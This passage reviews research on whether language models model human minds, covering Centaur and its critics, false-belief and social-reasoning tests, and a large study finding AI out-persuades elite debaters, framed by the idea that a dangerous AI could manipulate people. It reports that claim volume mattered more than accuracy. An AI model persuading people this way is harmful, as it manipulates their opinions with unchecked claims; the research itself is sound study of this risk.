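Plain Llama's score is more relevant to passive observation than Centaur's. Using only the text it was trained on and a participant's earlier choices in the same session, Llama scored nearly as well as the specialists' models. Centaur outperformed both because it was also trained on records of experiments.

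Centaur's critics have concentrated on a separate question, whether it explains anything. One of its tests was the two-step task, in which a player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet it reaches. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. If a ship goes to the other ship's planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will take the same ship again, while one who thinks about how the ships work will switch. Real players range from one extreme to the other.

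*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur reproduces this range when it plays the game itself, but objects that it has no explicit mechanism for thinking ahead about the ships. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that the same method would fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people, so a good fit tells us little about minds. The transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law raises a similar difficulty.

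Other critics ran their own experiments. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones, such as an order to always give a certain letter. Centaur's predictions got worse, but it often still predicted the choices that people had made under the real instructions. Liu and Ding concluded that it was relying on patterns in the data instead of understanding the task.

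Their result has a more charitable explanation. The prompts still contained each participant's earlier choices, which didn't follow the false instruction, so a good model should predict that the participant will keep ignoring it. But this explanation implies that Centaur can do much of its predicting from a person's recent habits. The memory test result is harder to excuse, because a model of human cognition should have roughly the same memory limits as humans.

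The original paper contains two partial answers to the critics. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships, on a gambling game with an extra option, and on logic problems of a type missing from its training. It predicted people's choices better than plain Llama in all three. They also used Centaur to improve another language model's explanation of how people choose between products. They used it to find choices that were predictable but that the explanation had missed, then revised the explanation until it predicted about as well as Centaur did. The result was a short rule that a person could read and test, though the researchers could not have read such a rule directly from Centaur.

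### Reasoning about beliefs

Tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs are a more direct way to check for a model of minds. In a standard example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. Anyone who understands false beliefs will expect her to think it contains chocolate.

In a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to several language models. To pass a task, a model had to answer all eight versions of it correctly, including some in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

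GPT-3.5, an earlier model, had failed after small changes to the story. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made Sam's bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, and the model still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. It seemed to be matching the story to a familiar type and giving the usual ending. Povinelli and Vonk had raised much the same doubt about chimpanzees.

Feedback training can make these tests harder to interpret. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on several kinds of social reasoning. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding hints and false beliefs, but it did badly when asked whether someone who made a tactless remark had known that it would hurt. When the researchers asked instead whether the person was more likely to have known or not, it usually answered correctly. It had done badly on the original question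 because it avoided committing to an answer, which may well have come from training it to be cautious.

A different test, SimpleToM, published by Yuling Gu and colleagues in 2024, checks whether a model can use what it infers about what people know. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o was right about 96 per cent of the time on whether characters like Mary knew about the problem, but only about half the time on what they would do next, such as whether Mary would pay for the crisps or report the mould. On whether an action like paying was reasonable, it was right about 15 per cent of the time, because it tended to blame characters for something they couldn't have known.

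Melanie Sclar and colleagues searched automatically for complicated stories that would be difficult for models, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 per cent on some sets of them. The search was designed to find the model's weakest points, so the figure describes only those. In a 2025 paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues reported a gap like the one in SimpleToM. Models could predict a partner's behaviour in simple games but failed to adapt their own play to it.

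All these tests measure prediction in small invented situations, and they provide little evidence about the newest systems. GPT-4o came out more than two years before the Astra model in Vivalt's study, and a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024 already did much better at predicting what characters like Mary would do. None of the tests separates what the models learned by reading from what they learned through feedback. They do show that a model can answer questions about what someone believes yet have little ability to use that belief to predict what the person will do.

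### Changing people's minds

One reader of *That Alien Message* argued that a dangerous AI wouldn't need to solve hard problems in biology if it could manipulate enough people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of influence in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again.

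The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems still changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary members of the public. No individual human did reliably better than the AI average.

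The AI's advantage came largely from writing more, and faster. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent, so how many claims a persuader made seems to have mattered more than whether they were true.

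Knowing the individual may matter less for persuasion than one would expect. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an earlier large study also found that facts persuaded people much more than tailored messages, though another study found a clear benefit from matching messages to a person's psychological profile. The first finding counts against Nick's assumption that different minds would call for different manipulation strategies. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single strategy gave the AI systems a statistically clear advantage in 45 of the 49 groups of participants.

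In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. But when the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on new donations after about four and a half months.

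This sort of influence is poor evidence that the AI understood anyone, since some of its advantage may have come from knowing many facts and writing quickly. It is also hard to attribute to passive observation, because feedback had shaped the AI systems and researchers had told them to use a strategy that had worked in earlier experiments.

### How far the knowledge would carry over

One reading of these results is that observation alone can be enough to usefully predict how people will behave, if the records are rich. Plain Llama's performance against psychologists' own models supports this reading because Llama had learned only from text. The forecasts of new experiments support it too, but less directly, because the systems that made them had also learned from feedback.

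The text that language models learned from was unusually informative. It included centuries of people explaining themselves to one another and reports of thousands of experiments, so much of the interaction that an observer would normally need had already taken place. An AI that read this text was in a much better position than one watching the makers of the falling-rock video through a window.

On the other reading, these systems reproduce the way people describe themselves and have no model of the mind that would hold up in unfamiliar conditions. The best evidence for this is the simulated people who acted on their climate beliefs, because the models' error matches how people like to describe themselves. The transparent bag, Centaur's memory for digits and GPT-4o's difficulty predicting what Mary would do also support this reading. The persuasion study fits either reading, because a system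 could win those arguments with or without a good model of its listener.

The first reading probably describes the newest models better under conditions similar to those people have written about. Some of Vivalt's questions concerned actions such as buying something, and her models could not have looked up the answers. But they might have forecast the results of stranger experiments less accurately. Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies whose results a machine can forecast so well, and suggests they try more ambitious ones. A harder test would use only experiments whose results surprised the people who designed them.
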